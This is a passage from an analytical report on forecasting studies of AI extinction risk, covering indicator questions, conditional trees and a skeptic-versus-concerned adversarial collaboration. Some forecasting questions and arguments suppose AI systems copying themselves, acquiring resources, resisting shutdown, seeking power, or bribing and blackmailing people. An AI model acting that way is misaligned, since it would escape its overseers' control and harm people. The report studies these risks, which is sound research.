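| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 34% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Human-machine intelligence parity, from Metaculus (2040) | 0.14% | 53% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 60% | 1.4 |
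| AI makes purchases on its own at large scale (2030) | 0.02% | 35% | 1.0 | 0.98% | 54% | 1.6 |

The averages in a row don't describe any one person's forecasts, so a 16 percent chance of administrative disempowerment can appear beside a relative risk of 13.

The superforecasters' two highest scores each depend on a single respondent. For administrative disempowerment, that respondent is the superforecaster whose answers produced the rare shock and its hundredfold rise in the forecast. The other seven gave the event an 18 percent chance on average, and their average relative risk was 1. Without the outlier, the question's score would fall from 3.55 percent to about 0.5 percent. If the other questions kept their scores, this one would drop from first to fifth among those resolving by 2030. Perhaps the outlier pictured something sinister while the others pictured bureaucratic software, since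 the question's wording covers both.

FRI's filter originally dropped the question about a million deaths, probably because the filter ranked questions by the median superforecaster, which one person's strong opinion barely affects. FRI brought the question back for the follow-up survey and ranked the results by the mean, and one strong opinion put it first.

McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an apparent outlier in such a small group may represent a real faction in the wider population. That is possible, but the outlier on administrative disempowerment wasn't very consistent. In the one-minute round, the same person's answers gave that question 1.8 percent of the maximum instead of 25 percent. They gave the pathogen question 43 percent, then 1.2 percent two months later, though its wording had changed in between. The others' answers changed too. Everyone who rated revenue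 growth in the one-minute round gave answers that gave it a score of zero, but it then came second for 2030. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between one-minute and considered scores was 0.03.

The correlation for the later questions was 0.99. But the question about a million deaths scored between 6 and 7 percent both times because of a single outlier, and an answer that extreme can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

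FRI also checked the rankings by repeatedly resampling the answers it had. Among the superforecasters' later questions, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI ranked above the others in 87 percent of comparisons, and the million deaths did so in 67 percent. The shutdown is therefore probably the safer choice of indicator for this group, despite its lower average. The evidence for this is weak, because no difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group. After FRI corrected for the number of comparisons, every p-value among the superforecasters was 1, and the lowest among the experts was 0.638.

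### The experts' late indicators

The experts' highest-scoring question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what people intend. AGI here means a system that passes demanding tests of general knowledge and programming. The question resolves yes unless some system passes those tests, does well on tests of alignment, and convinces leading safety researchers that it isn't pretending to be aligned.

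A yes, meaning that there was no aligned AGI, would raise the experts' forecasts by only about half, but a no would also lower them considerably. An expert with the group's average numbers would go from 17 percent to about 25 percent after a yes and to about 10 percent after a no. The superforecasters would instead lower their forecasts by about a fifth after a yes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built any AGI. The question's wording doesn't distinguish a world where AGI is dangerous from one where it never arrived.

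Both of the experts' top indicators resolve in 2070. On average, the experts gave the later questions 5.9 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.63 percent for questions resolving by 2030. The difference is statistically significant (p = .043) and holds when any one question or respondent is removed, which makes it one of the study's sturdier results. This is awkward for a method meant to supply early evidence, because the experts expected to learn only about a tenth as much from the events due by 2030. The superforecasters rated the two groups of questions about the same, averaging 1.2 percent for the early ones and 1.5 percent for the later ones.

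McCaslin and colleagues accept that many of the questions FRI discarded might have done better with these experts than the ones it kept. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own, although the stand-ins did moderately well on later questions. The question about AI making purchases, one of two that FRI had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

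### Concrete harm or alignment?

Fifteen of the 21 expert interviews produced indicators about alignment, and ten produced indicators about concrete harms, such as deaths, financial damage or threats to political order. Each topic accounts for about a third of the 75 questions. By comparison, 18 percent of the AI questions that FRI collected from platforms were about alignment and 10 percent were about harms.

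In the surveys, the two questions that scored highest for superforecasters were about concrete harms, while the top two for experts were about whether alignment has succeeded or looks difficult. FRI tentatively suggests that skeptics see alignment as a technical problem much like others that people have solved. If so, they expect somebody to solve it when necessary, and news about it changes their forecasts little.

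The contrast between the experts and the superforecasters is not clear-cut. The experts never saw the question about a million deaths, so they couldn't rate the most severe harm on the list. Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first for 2030, and both placed the shutdown of a power-seeking AI in the top half. Every expert in the sample was more worried than every superforecaster, so the study can't separate the effect of their views on AI from that of their professions or forecasting skill. McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence weak and say they can't rule out noise.

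They do suggest to governments that close tracking of AI capabilities and investment may get too much weight as a guide to existential risk. The ratings give this only mixed support. The question on growth in deep learning revenue ranked second among the superforecasters' 2030 questions, and the one on human-machine parity, which is purely about capabilities, ranked third among all the experts' questions.

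### The comparison with popular questions

FRI's main claim compares two sets of questions, thirteen from the interviews and ten from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. It chose the ten mainly for the number of people who had forecast on them. The highest-scoring of the ten asked whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, and it scored 0.28 percent with the superforecasters. Two others, on whether a language model would beat a leading chess grandmaster and whether an AI could make a good full-length film, scored 0.00. Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions.

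Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .10). The question about a million deaths supplies about two thirds of the later interview questions' combined score, which helps explain why the larger ratio is less certain. Removing the outlying answer on administrative disempowerment would reduce the ninefold ratio by about a third, to around six.

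A sixfold advantage would still be large, but the contest was uneven. Popular platform questions mostly concern things that people find interesting or important in themselves, and nobody had picked them for what they imply about extinction. Most of the interview questions had passed a filter for informativeness, with the same superforecasters among the judges. So FRI compared a selection of the best of its own 75 with the most popular platform questions, when it could have run the same filter over the 265 that it had collected. (The filter's scores for 2030 predicted the later ones so badly that this may have helped less than one would expect.)

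McCaslin and colleagues agree that deliberately searching for informative questions should work better than selecting questions without regard to informativeness. They still consider the result useful because the platforms didn't measure or reward informativeness, and they hope the platforms will start. They don't consider the comparison decisive, and they expect a larger study to produce noticeably different numbers.

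Another limit is that only the skeptical superforecasters judged the full comparison, so it is unknown whether concerned experts would find a ninefold difference. The experts rated just two platform questions. Human-machine parity ranked above all but two of the interview questions they saw, and a bet on whether a computer will pass a version of the Turing test by 2029 ranked last.

FRI had better evidence that the interviews produced something new. A team member compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about alignment with the existing platform questions, and judged that those questions mostly or fully covered only two. This was one person's opinion, but experts also told the interviewers that the exercise had made them think in ways they otherwise wouldn't have.

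### Sixteen combinations

To allow for overlap between indicators, FRI went back to the superforecasters in early 2024 and asked about four of their top questions in combination: administrative disempowerment, extinction-level pathogens, the million deaths and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Seven of them estimated the chance of each of the sixteen combinations, and the chance of extinction if that combination occurred. FRI made sure each person's sixteen probabilities added up to 100 percent and showed respondents the overall forecast their answers implied.

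FRI then simplified the tree to two questions: whether experts will judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible at low cost, and whether AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without prompting an effective response. The superforecasters gave a 2.82 percent chance that both would happen, which would raise their average forecast of extinction from 0.94 percent to 6.21 percent. If neither happened, the forecast would fall by about half. In the full tree, the forecast would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

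The rise to 6.21 percent is a factor of 6.6. Multiplying the separate relative risks for the two events, 1.9 and 23, would give a factor of about 44. Part of the difference is probably due to overlap between the events, and part comes from averaging, since one respondent accounts for much of the 23.

On these average numbers, more than four fifths of the forecast risk of extinction from AI lies in futures where at least one of the two warning events doesn't happen first. The worst branch, where both happen, contributes 0.0282 × 6.21, or about 0.18 percentage points, to the overall forecast of 0.94%.

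The starting figure of 0.94 percent is well above the 0.25 percent average in the main survey of July 2023. Five of the seven respondents had not changed their overall forecasts, but one had gone from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2. FRI doesn't know whether these two changed their forecasts because of news in the intervening months or because they had thought through sixteen scenarios. The 4.2 percent forecast alone adds 0.6 percentage points to a seven-person average, so the tree's overall level of risk depends heavily on one comparatively worried superforecaster.

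### What the method costs

FRI conducted 24 interviews, revised the questions several times and ran multiple surveys. The main survey alone took a superforecaster more than four hours at the suggested pace. Experts were willing to talk for an hour but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, which partly explains why the study has so few expert ratings. McCaslin and colleagues think the full procedure makes sense only for very important, well-funded topics. For other uses, they recommend asking for fewer indicators, writing one or two questions per interview, and perhaps having language models or paid crowds do some of the writing and filtering.

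Holding fewer interviews would be a riskier way to save money. FRI's question codes show that a single interviewee supplied the questions about administrative disempowerment, a million deaths and the absence of aligned AGI. In both groups and both periods, the top-scoring question was one of these three. FRI could hardly have known in advance which of the 24 interviewees would supply them.

Some early evidence supports the cheaper alternative. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a later essay on work by Rajashree Agrawal and a colleague, describes a small contest at Manifest, a forecasting conference, in 2023. Half of the participants wrote indicators for a hard question. The other half judged those indicators and some written by a language model, without knowing which were which. On average, the judges found the model's indicators more informative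 than the human ones.

The essay also questions whether one tree can serve everybody. Two indicators may be redundant for someone who attributes both to institutional competence, while each may be essential for someone who doesn't think in those terms. It proposes that people build their own trees and then forecast on each other's. FRI's ratings fit this concern, since every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it.

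To collect more forecasts, McCaslin and colleagues put the extinction question on Metaculus in August 2024, along with four of the most informative indicators and a pair of conditional questions for each. They suspect that such technical questions are less fun to answer and may attract few people. They also propose asking the original forecasters about extinction again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether those forecasters change their forecasts as they predicted.

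## What happened when skeptics and concerned experts looked for shared cruxes?

In the conditional trees study, experts and superforecasters rated indicators separately, without having to debate each other. FRI also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to agree in advance on what evidence would bear on their dispute. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe (Rosenberg et al., 2024). The skeptical and concerned groups were still far apart at the end, and the best shared crux they found would on average bring a typical pair's forecasts only about one percentage point closer.

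### Who took part and what they did

FRI chose the participants because they disagreed. The eleven skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had stood out for well-argued forecasts and a collaborative manner. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. FRI recruited them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search. Several had strong public records on short-range forecasts.

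The group names exaggerate the contrast a little, because many of the skeptics described themselves as worried about AI. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

FRI asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to 10. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Some of the difference came from extra material FRI gave the skeptics. They read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century*, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

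Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then suggest possible cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the other discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned roughly eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each question. They spent about an hour each on four questions, some of which were more careful versions of earlier ones. FRI used participants' other answers to calculate what their forecasts would be if a question resolved "no".

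### What counted as a catastrophe

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Human extinction would count, and so would an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that one of two things begins before 2100:

- world economic output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break
- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break

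AI would count as the cause if more than 80 percent of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. If all humans chose to become digital entities, that would not count as a catastrophe.

A collapse of this kind would be even harder to score than extinction, because nobody could confirm it for a million years. The definition also excludes disasters that most people would call catastrophic, such as AI killing nine tenths of humanity, if the survivors then rebuilt.

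FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance, ten times the group's initial figure for existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave it 32 percent, so the groups' disagreement wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive.

### How far opinions moved

The final medians were 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics, according to the report's abstract. The groups had started at 25 percent and 0.10 percent.

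| P(existential catastrophe from AI by 2100) | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while another's rose only to correct a typing error. Excluding that correction, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, but the skeptics' changes largely cancelled out.

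One person, who went from 60 percent to 30, accounted for nearly three fifths of the fall in the concerned group's mean. The mean fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total across eleven people. Others made much smaller changes, such as from 25 to 20 percent or from 21 to 18.

The debate also doesn't account for all of these changes. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who became less worried, including the one who halved a forecast of 60 percent, cited the response from governments or the public. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The project had no comparison group of people who followed the same news but didn't join the discussions, so it can't show how much participants would have changed their forecasts anyway.

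Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't report many clear conversions either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and roughly 41 percent said it was complicated.

### The best shared crux

The strongest crux concerned METR, an organisation that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. (It was called ARC Evals at the time.) The question was whether METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can do three things:

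- make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help
- obtain the resources they need to run and to copy themselves
- resist being shut down outside a controlled environment

The models would have to show these abilities in real-world conditions or in a close simulation, and the evaluators would decide by their own standards what was good enough.

The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. A yes would raise the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but that would close less than one percentage point of a gap of more than twenty. A no would leave the skeptics' median at 0.1 percent and lower the concerned group's from 25 to 22.8 percent.

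The concerned group's median would be unchanged at 25 percent after a yes, but its members disagreed about the effect. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived so soon, while others would be less worried because evaluators were competent enough to catch it. Some thought the two effects might balance. A participant whom FRI calls Riley wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out."

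The skeptics agreed more about the direction. Only one of them, James, doubted that these abilities were very likely to be dangerous. He pointed out that a model might only barely meet the criteria, that the question didn't require it to harm anyone, and that a yes answer would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

To see whether the answer would bring people together, FRI paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs, and calculated the value of discrimination for each. The median pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned. (All the names are aliases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the participants' conditional forecasts and the code for the analysis.)

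| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Only a no would bring them closer. Pooling their odds gives a 22 percent chance of a yes, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than it is now.

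Rosenberg and colleagues give an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.22 points, or 5.35 percent. The 5.35 percent is correct for their logarithmic measure of disagreement, but they seem to have applied it to the gap in percentage points. The difference is small, and they round the reduction to about one point in their abstract.

### Why only one point?

Yael's two possible forecasts are 11 points apart, which sounds like plenty of room for the gap to close. But since Yael's own expected update is zero, the gap narrows on average only because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than the pooled estimate does:

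expected narrowing ≈ (0.315 − 0.222) × (30.5 − 19.4) ≈ 1.0 point

The first bracket is the difference between Yael's chance of a yes and the pooled chance. The second is how much Yael's forecast depends on the answer. Blake's forecasts after a yes and after a no are so similar that they add almost nothing.

The question would be a better crux for Riley and a skeptic called Flint. Riley's forecast would be 35 percent after a yes and 23.9 percent after a no, which is the same 11-point difference as Yael's. But Riley put the chance of a yes at 55 percent, while Flint put it at 1 percent. Their pooled estimate is 10 percent, so the expected narrowing is about (0.55 − 0.10) × 11.1, or 5 points. By FRI's measure, the question would remove 23 percent of their disagreement. It would remove much less for Blake and Yael, the typical pair, because they mostly agree about what the evaluators will find.

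The ceiling rule leaves little room for a crux to work instead by alarming the skeptics, since someone at 0.1 percent can give at most a 1-in-200 chance to ever reaching 20 percent. The skeptics may be wrong, and then a yes might surprise them badly. But in any calculation that gives their probabilities much weight, most of the expected convergence comes from concerned people becoming less worried.

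Even so, the METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and longer versions together. The next most successful question, which was best for seven pairs, was whether an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked. For many other pairs, the METR question would make no difference to the disagreement, and for a few it would widen it.

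### The other candidates for 2030

The table gives ten of the 36 questions that resolve by 2030. For each group, the two columns after P(c) give the forecast of catastrophe after each answer. All of these are group medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people. The last column is the expected share of the median pair's disagreement that the answer would remove. A minus sign means disagreement would grow.

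| Event by 2030 | Concerned: P(c) | After yes | After no | Skeptics: P(c) | After yes | After no | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 5.4% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 2.0% |
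| Computing power needed for top results in a major AI field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 32% | 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 1.4% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.0% |
| AI, acting on its own, sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.0% |
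| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% | −2.0% |
| US government implements at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 20% | 22.9% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.10% | −7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | −10.3% |

The negative values follow from the same arithmetic as Yael's one point. A question tends to narrow disagreement when the concerned person expects bad news that the skeptic doesn't, because a compromise estimate would then somewhat reassure the concerned person. It tends to widen disagreement when the concerned person expects good news that the skeptic doesn't.

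The clearest case is the question of whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. Riley gave this a 20 percent chance and would lower a 30 percent forecast of catastrophe to 15 percent if it happened, or raise it to almost 34 percent if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, gave the event a 1 percent chance and wouldn't change her catastrophe forecast either way. Their pooled probability for the event is much lower than Riley's, so the expected gap between their catastrophe forecasts grows from 30 points to about 33.

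The groups also found different questions informative. The most informative question for the concerned group was about alignment researchers, at 2.43 percent of the maximum value of information. For the skeptics, it was about superforecasters, at 1.15 percent. So each group would learn most from hearing that people like its own members had changed their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result wouldn't affect their forecasts. The other four questions in each group's top five did not overlap. Three of the concerned group's four were about alignment or dangerous capabilities, while the skeptics' four included questions about lethal technologies and AI interference in elections.

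Individuals often had a more informative question than these group rankings suggest, because people within the same group chose different questions. If each person could learn the answer to one question chosen to suit them, the median concerned participant would expect to remove 5.3 percent of the uncertainty about catastrophe, and the median skeptic 9.5 percent.

Six questions, some of them on popular topics, were useless as cruxes because they had no value of information for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and whether Democrats and Republicans would divide sharply over AI. Many participants thought that 4 percent growth wouldn't be very surprising and saw no clear connection with AI risk. In other cases, the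 wording was probably the problem. Both groups considered it important whether AI systems seeking very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, yet neither of two questions about this idea changed the median participant's forecast.

The order of most questions in the ranking is unreliable because each group had only eleven people and most forecasts took ten minutes. The concerned group's top questions were among the few that stayed near the top when FRI tested the effect of chance.

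One longer-range question was more informative to the concerned group than any due by 2030, scoring 8.9 percent of the maximum. The question was whether world economic output would reach 115 percent of its previous peak within a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 percent chance and the median skeptic 2 percent, and every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Although the groups' forecasts were far apart, learning the answer would be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5 percent.

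### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of harms over a much longer period. Any of these would count:

- people deliberately use AI to cause human extinction
- AI causes human extinction, intentionally or not
- misuse or misalignment of AI reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level
- average human well-being falls below 4 out of 10 because of misuse, misalignment or accidents involving AI

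| When one of these harms happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' three periods add up to nearly 40 percent instead of 30, because medians of separate answers don't have to add up.)

Over the whole period the groups differ by only ten points. The concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics expect it to be spread over the following centuries. A forecast that stops in 2100 therefore understates the skeptics' overall worry about AI. James said in one of the calls that his view of existential risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

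But the 40 and 30 percent totals cover very different outcomes, so two people could give the same total while one was thinking mainly of extinction and the other of widespread misery. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance to AI intentionally causing extinction before 2100 and 3 percent to AI doing so unintentionally. The skeptics' medians were 0.02 and 0.01 percent. The skeptics were more pessimistic about misuse of AI causing a large drop in well-being by 2100, at 4 percent compared with 2 percent for the concerned group.

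The groups gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities but disagreed about what would follow. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave a 20 percent chance that people would build such AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics said never.

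## Why did the debate and its cruxes move views so little?

After eight weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was still more than a hundred times the skeptics'. Participants also expected that learning what happens by 2030 would barely narrow the gap. The first result reflects how people responded to argument, and the second reflects how much they think the next few years can reveal about 2100, so the two together don't show that nobody was willing to change their mind. A person unmoved by every argument could still expect to become far more worried if an AI escaped its developers' control, and a person who changed a forecast after one good conversation could expect to learn nothing more until 2080.

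### Expecting to learn little by 2030

Small expected changes can be reasonable. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the skeptics' low starting forecasts limit how often they can expect to be alarmed. But the skeptics can still respond strongly when something does alarm them. The median skeptic gave only about a 1-in-400 chance that AI systems would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but would raise their forecast from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if that happened.

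Timing also matters, because in 2023 the year 2030 was seven years away and 2100 was 77. Most skeptics thought AI would take centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, if it ever did, so it makes sense that they expected most of the evidence to come after 2030. This explanation fits the concerned group less well, because they expected the change around the middle of this century. A change that soon would probably produce some fairly telling signs by 2030.

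Perhaps the project didn't find the right questions. FRI also asked about each event separately, so the results don't show how far several surprises at once would move people. Two people may picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines something harmless that only technically meets the criteria. The skeptic's small change in forecast would then be weak evidence of how they would react to the event the other person imagined.

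It is harder to say whether the debate itself should have moved people more. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start from identical priors (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence), and they all know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone is rational, then their current probabilities must be the same. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. FRI's participants probably didn't meet the other conditions either. Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups started from different priors and didn't trust each other's reasoning enough to give much weight to each other's opinions.

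### Did they understand each other?

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the participants had never properly engaged. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought many of them had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to address these complaints, with more hours per person, better-informed advocates for the concerned side, and moderated calls.

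At the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants gave much the same list when they tried to state the skeptics' case. Skeptics stated the concerned group's case about as well, citing rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and developers' incentives to be careless. Blake, a skeptic, also complained on the concerned group's behalf of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness."

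Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups kept disagreeing because of misunderstanding or lack of effort. That seems fair, although listing an opponent's arguments is an easy test and FRI itself judged how well the lists matched. FRI's list of the skeptics' summaries also omits at least one argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission may mean little, since FRI quotes only one person making this argument in the survey, but the argument is close to the centre of the dispute.

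Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, but three concerned participants were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants thought the other side still misunderstood their arguments. FRI accepts that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

### Did they expect different things to happen?

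Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Learning whether the growth occurred would remove about 99 percent of their disagreement.

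The real groups also expected different things by 2030. The median concerned participant gave an 80 percent chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, while the median skeptic gave it 10 percent. But neither thought the answer would change their forecast of catastrophe. When an event did matter, as in the METR question, the groups' forecasts usually remained far apart even after they assumed it had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term question could account for roughly 5 to 10 percent of the disagreement.

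Some pairs were more like Alice and Bob, and their near-term expectations mattered more than the group medians suggest. Pascal, a concerned participant who put the risk at 9 percent, gave a 75 percent chance that by 2030 an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked. Ash, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.1 percent, gave it a 10 percent chance. By FRI's measure, learning the answer would remove about 22 percent of their disagreement.

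The evidence that the groups disagreed about the longer term is much stronger. FRI read the skeptics' written reasons and called three of the skeptics to find out why they expected very capable AI this century but thought it would take so much longer to displace humans. The skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought machines would master physical work more slowly than thinking, and would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Some in the concerned group replied that an AI wouldn't need robots, because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, and that AI would accelerate its own development once it matched human researchers.

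The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics thought the possible goals varied enormously and that few would require killing everyone. Blake compared humanity to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but have never tried to exterminate worldwide. The concerned group thought almost any ambitious goal would give an AI reasons to take resources from people and to stop them from interfering. Riley argued that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60 percent of humanity would probably not care about sparing the rest.

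Skeptics answered that deception and violence have drawbacks and might not be useful strategies. Some also expected AI trained on human data to pick up human values. Stella, on the concerned side, objected that a system can learn to imitate human behaviour without acquiring the processes behind it, and might then behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

These arguments show where the forecasts differ, but they are partly circular as an explanation. A forecast of extinction by 2100 is itself a long-term expectation, so people who disagree about it will also disagree about some of the steps leading to extinction. The participants had read many of the same arguments and still judged those steps very differently.

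### Where does the burden of proof lie?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that views moved so little partly because of worldviews that have little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than they are.

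Teshi, a concerned participant, described the two approaches as "default-success" and "default-failure." The skeptics tended to list what has to go wrong for humanity to die out and to multiply the probabilities. The concerned group tended to list what has to go right. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. If extinction needs four steps, each with a 20 percent chance given the ones before it, the risk is

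0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent

If survival needs four things to go right, each with a 93 percent chance given the ones before it, the risk is

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25, or 25 percent

These are close to the two groups' starting medians. If both lists were complete, the two methods would give the same answer, because the probabilities of extinction and survival add up to 100 percent. But the first calculation assumes no other route to extinction, and the second assumes that a single failure is fatal. A person can therefore find every step on both lists plausible and still not know which calculation to believe.

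The groups also put different weight on theory. Blake, a skeptic, said in one call, "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory." Gus, another skeptic, distrusted thought experiments after spending a lot of time on them at college. The concerned group was more willing to follow an argument through several steps without a real-world demonstration, because it thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide. When its members used history, some pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Skeptics were more likely to mention the Y2K scare, or how long people take to adopt new technology.

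These differences would explain why an accepted theoretical solution to alignment would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry but not change the median skeptic's view. They would also explain why two months of conversation changed views so little, because the skeptics were waiting for demonstrations and conversation mostly supplied more arguments.

Worldview is probably the best of FRI's explanations, but it has the least direct evidence. FRI noticed the pattern in what participants wrote and said about AI, and didn't measure their worldviews separately. Someone may first decide that extinction is unlikely and only then adopt the view that theories usually fail. A better test would ask both groups about theoretical predictions in other fields. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every source of extinction they considered. This hints at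 a general difference in outlook, but the difference was much larger for AI, so something about AI in particular seems to matter too. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why the groups reason differently, and mention training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes.

### Selection, loyalty and small groups

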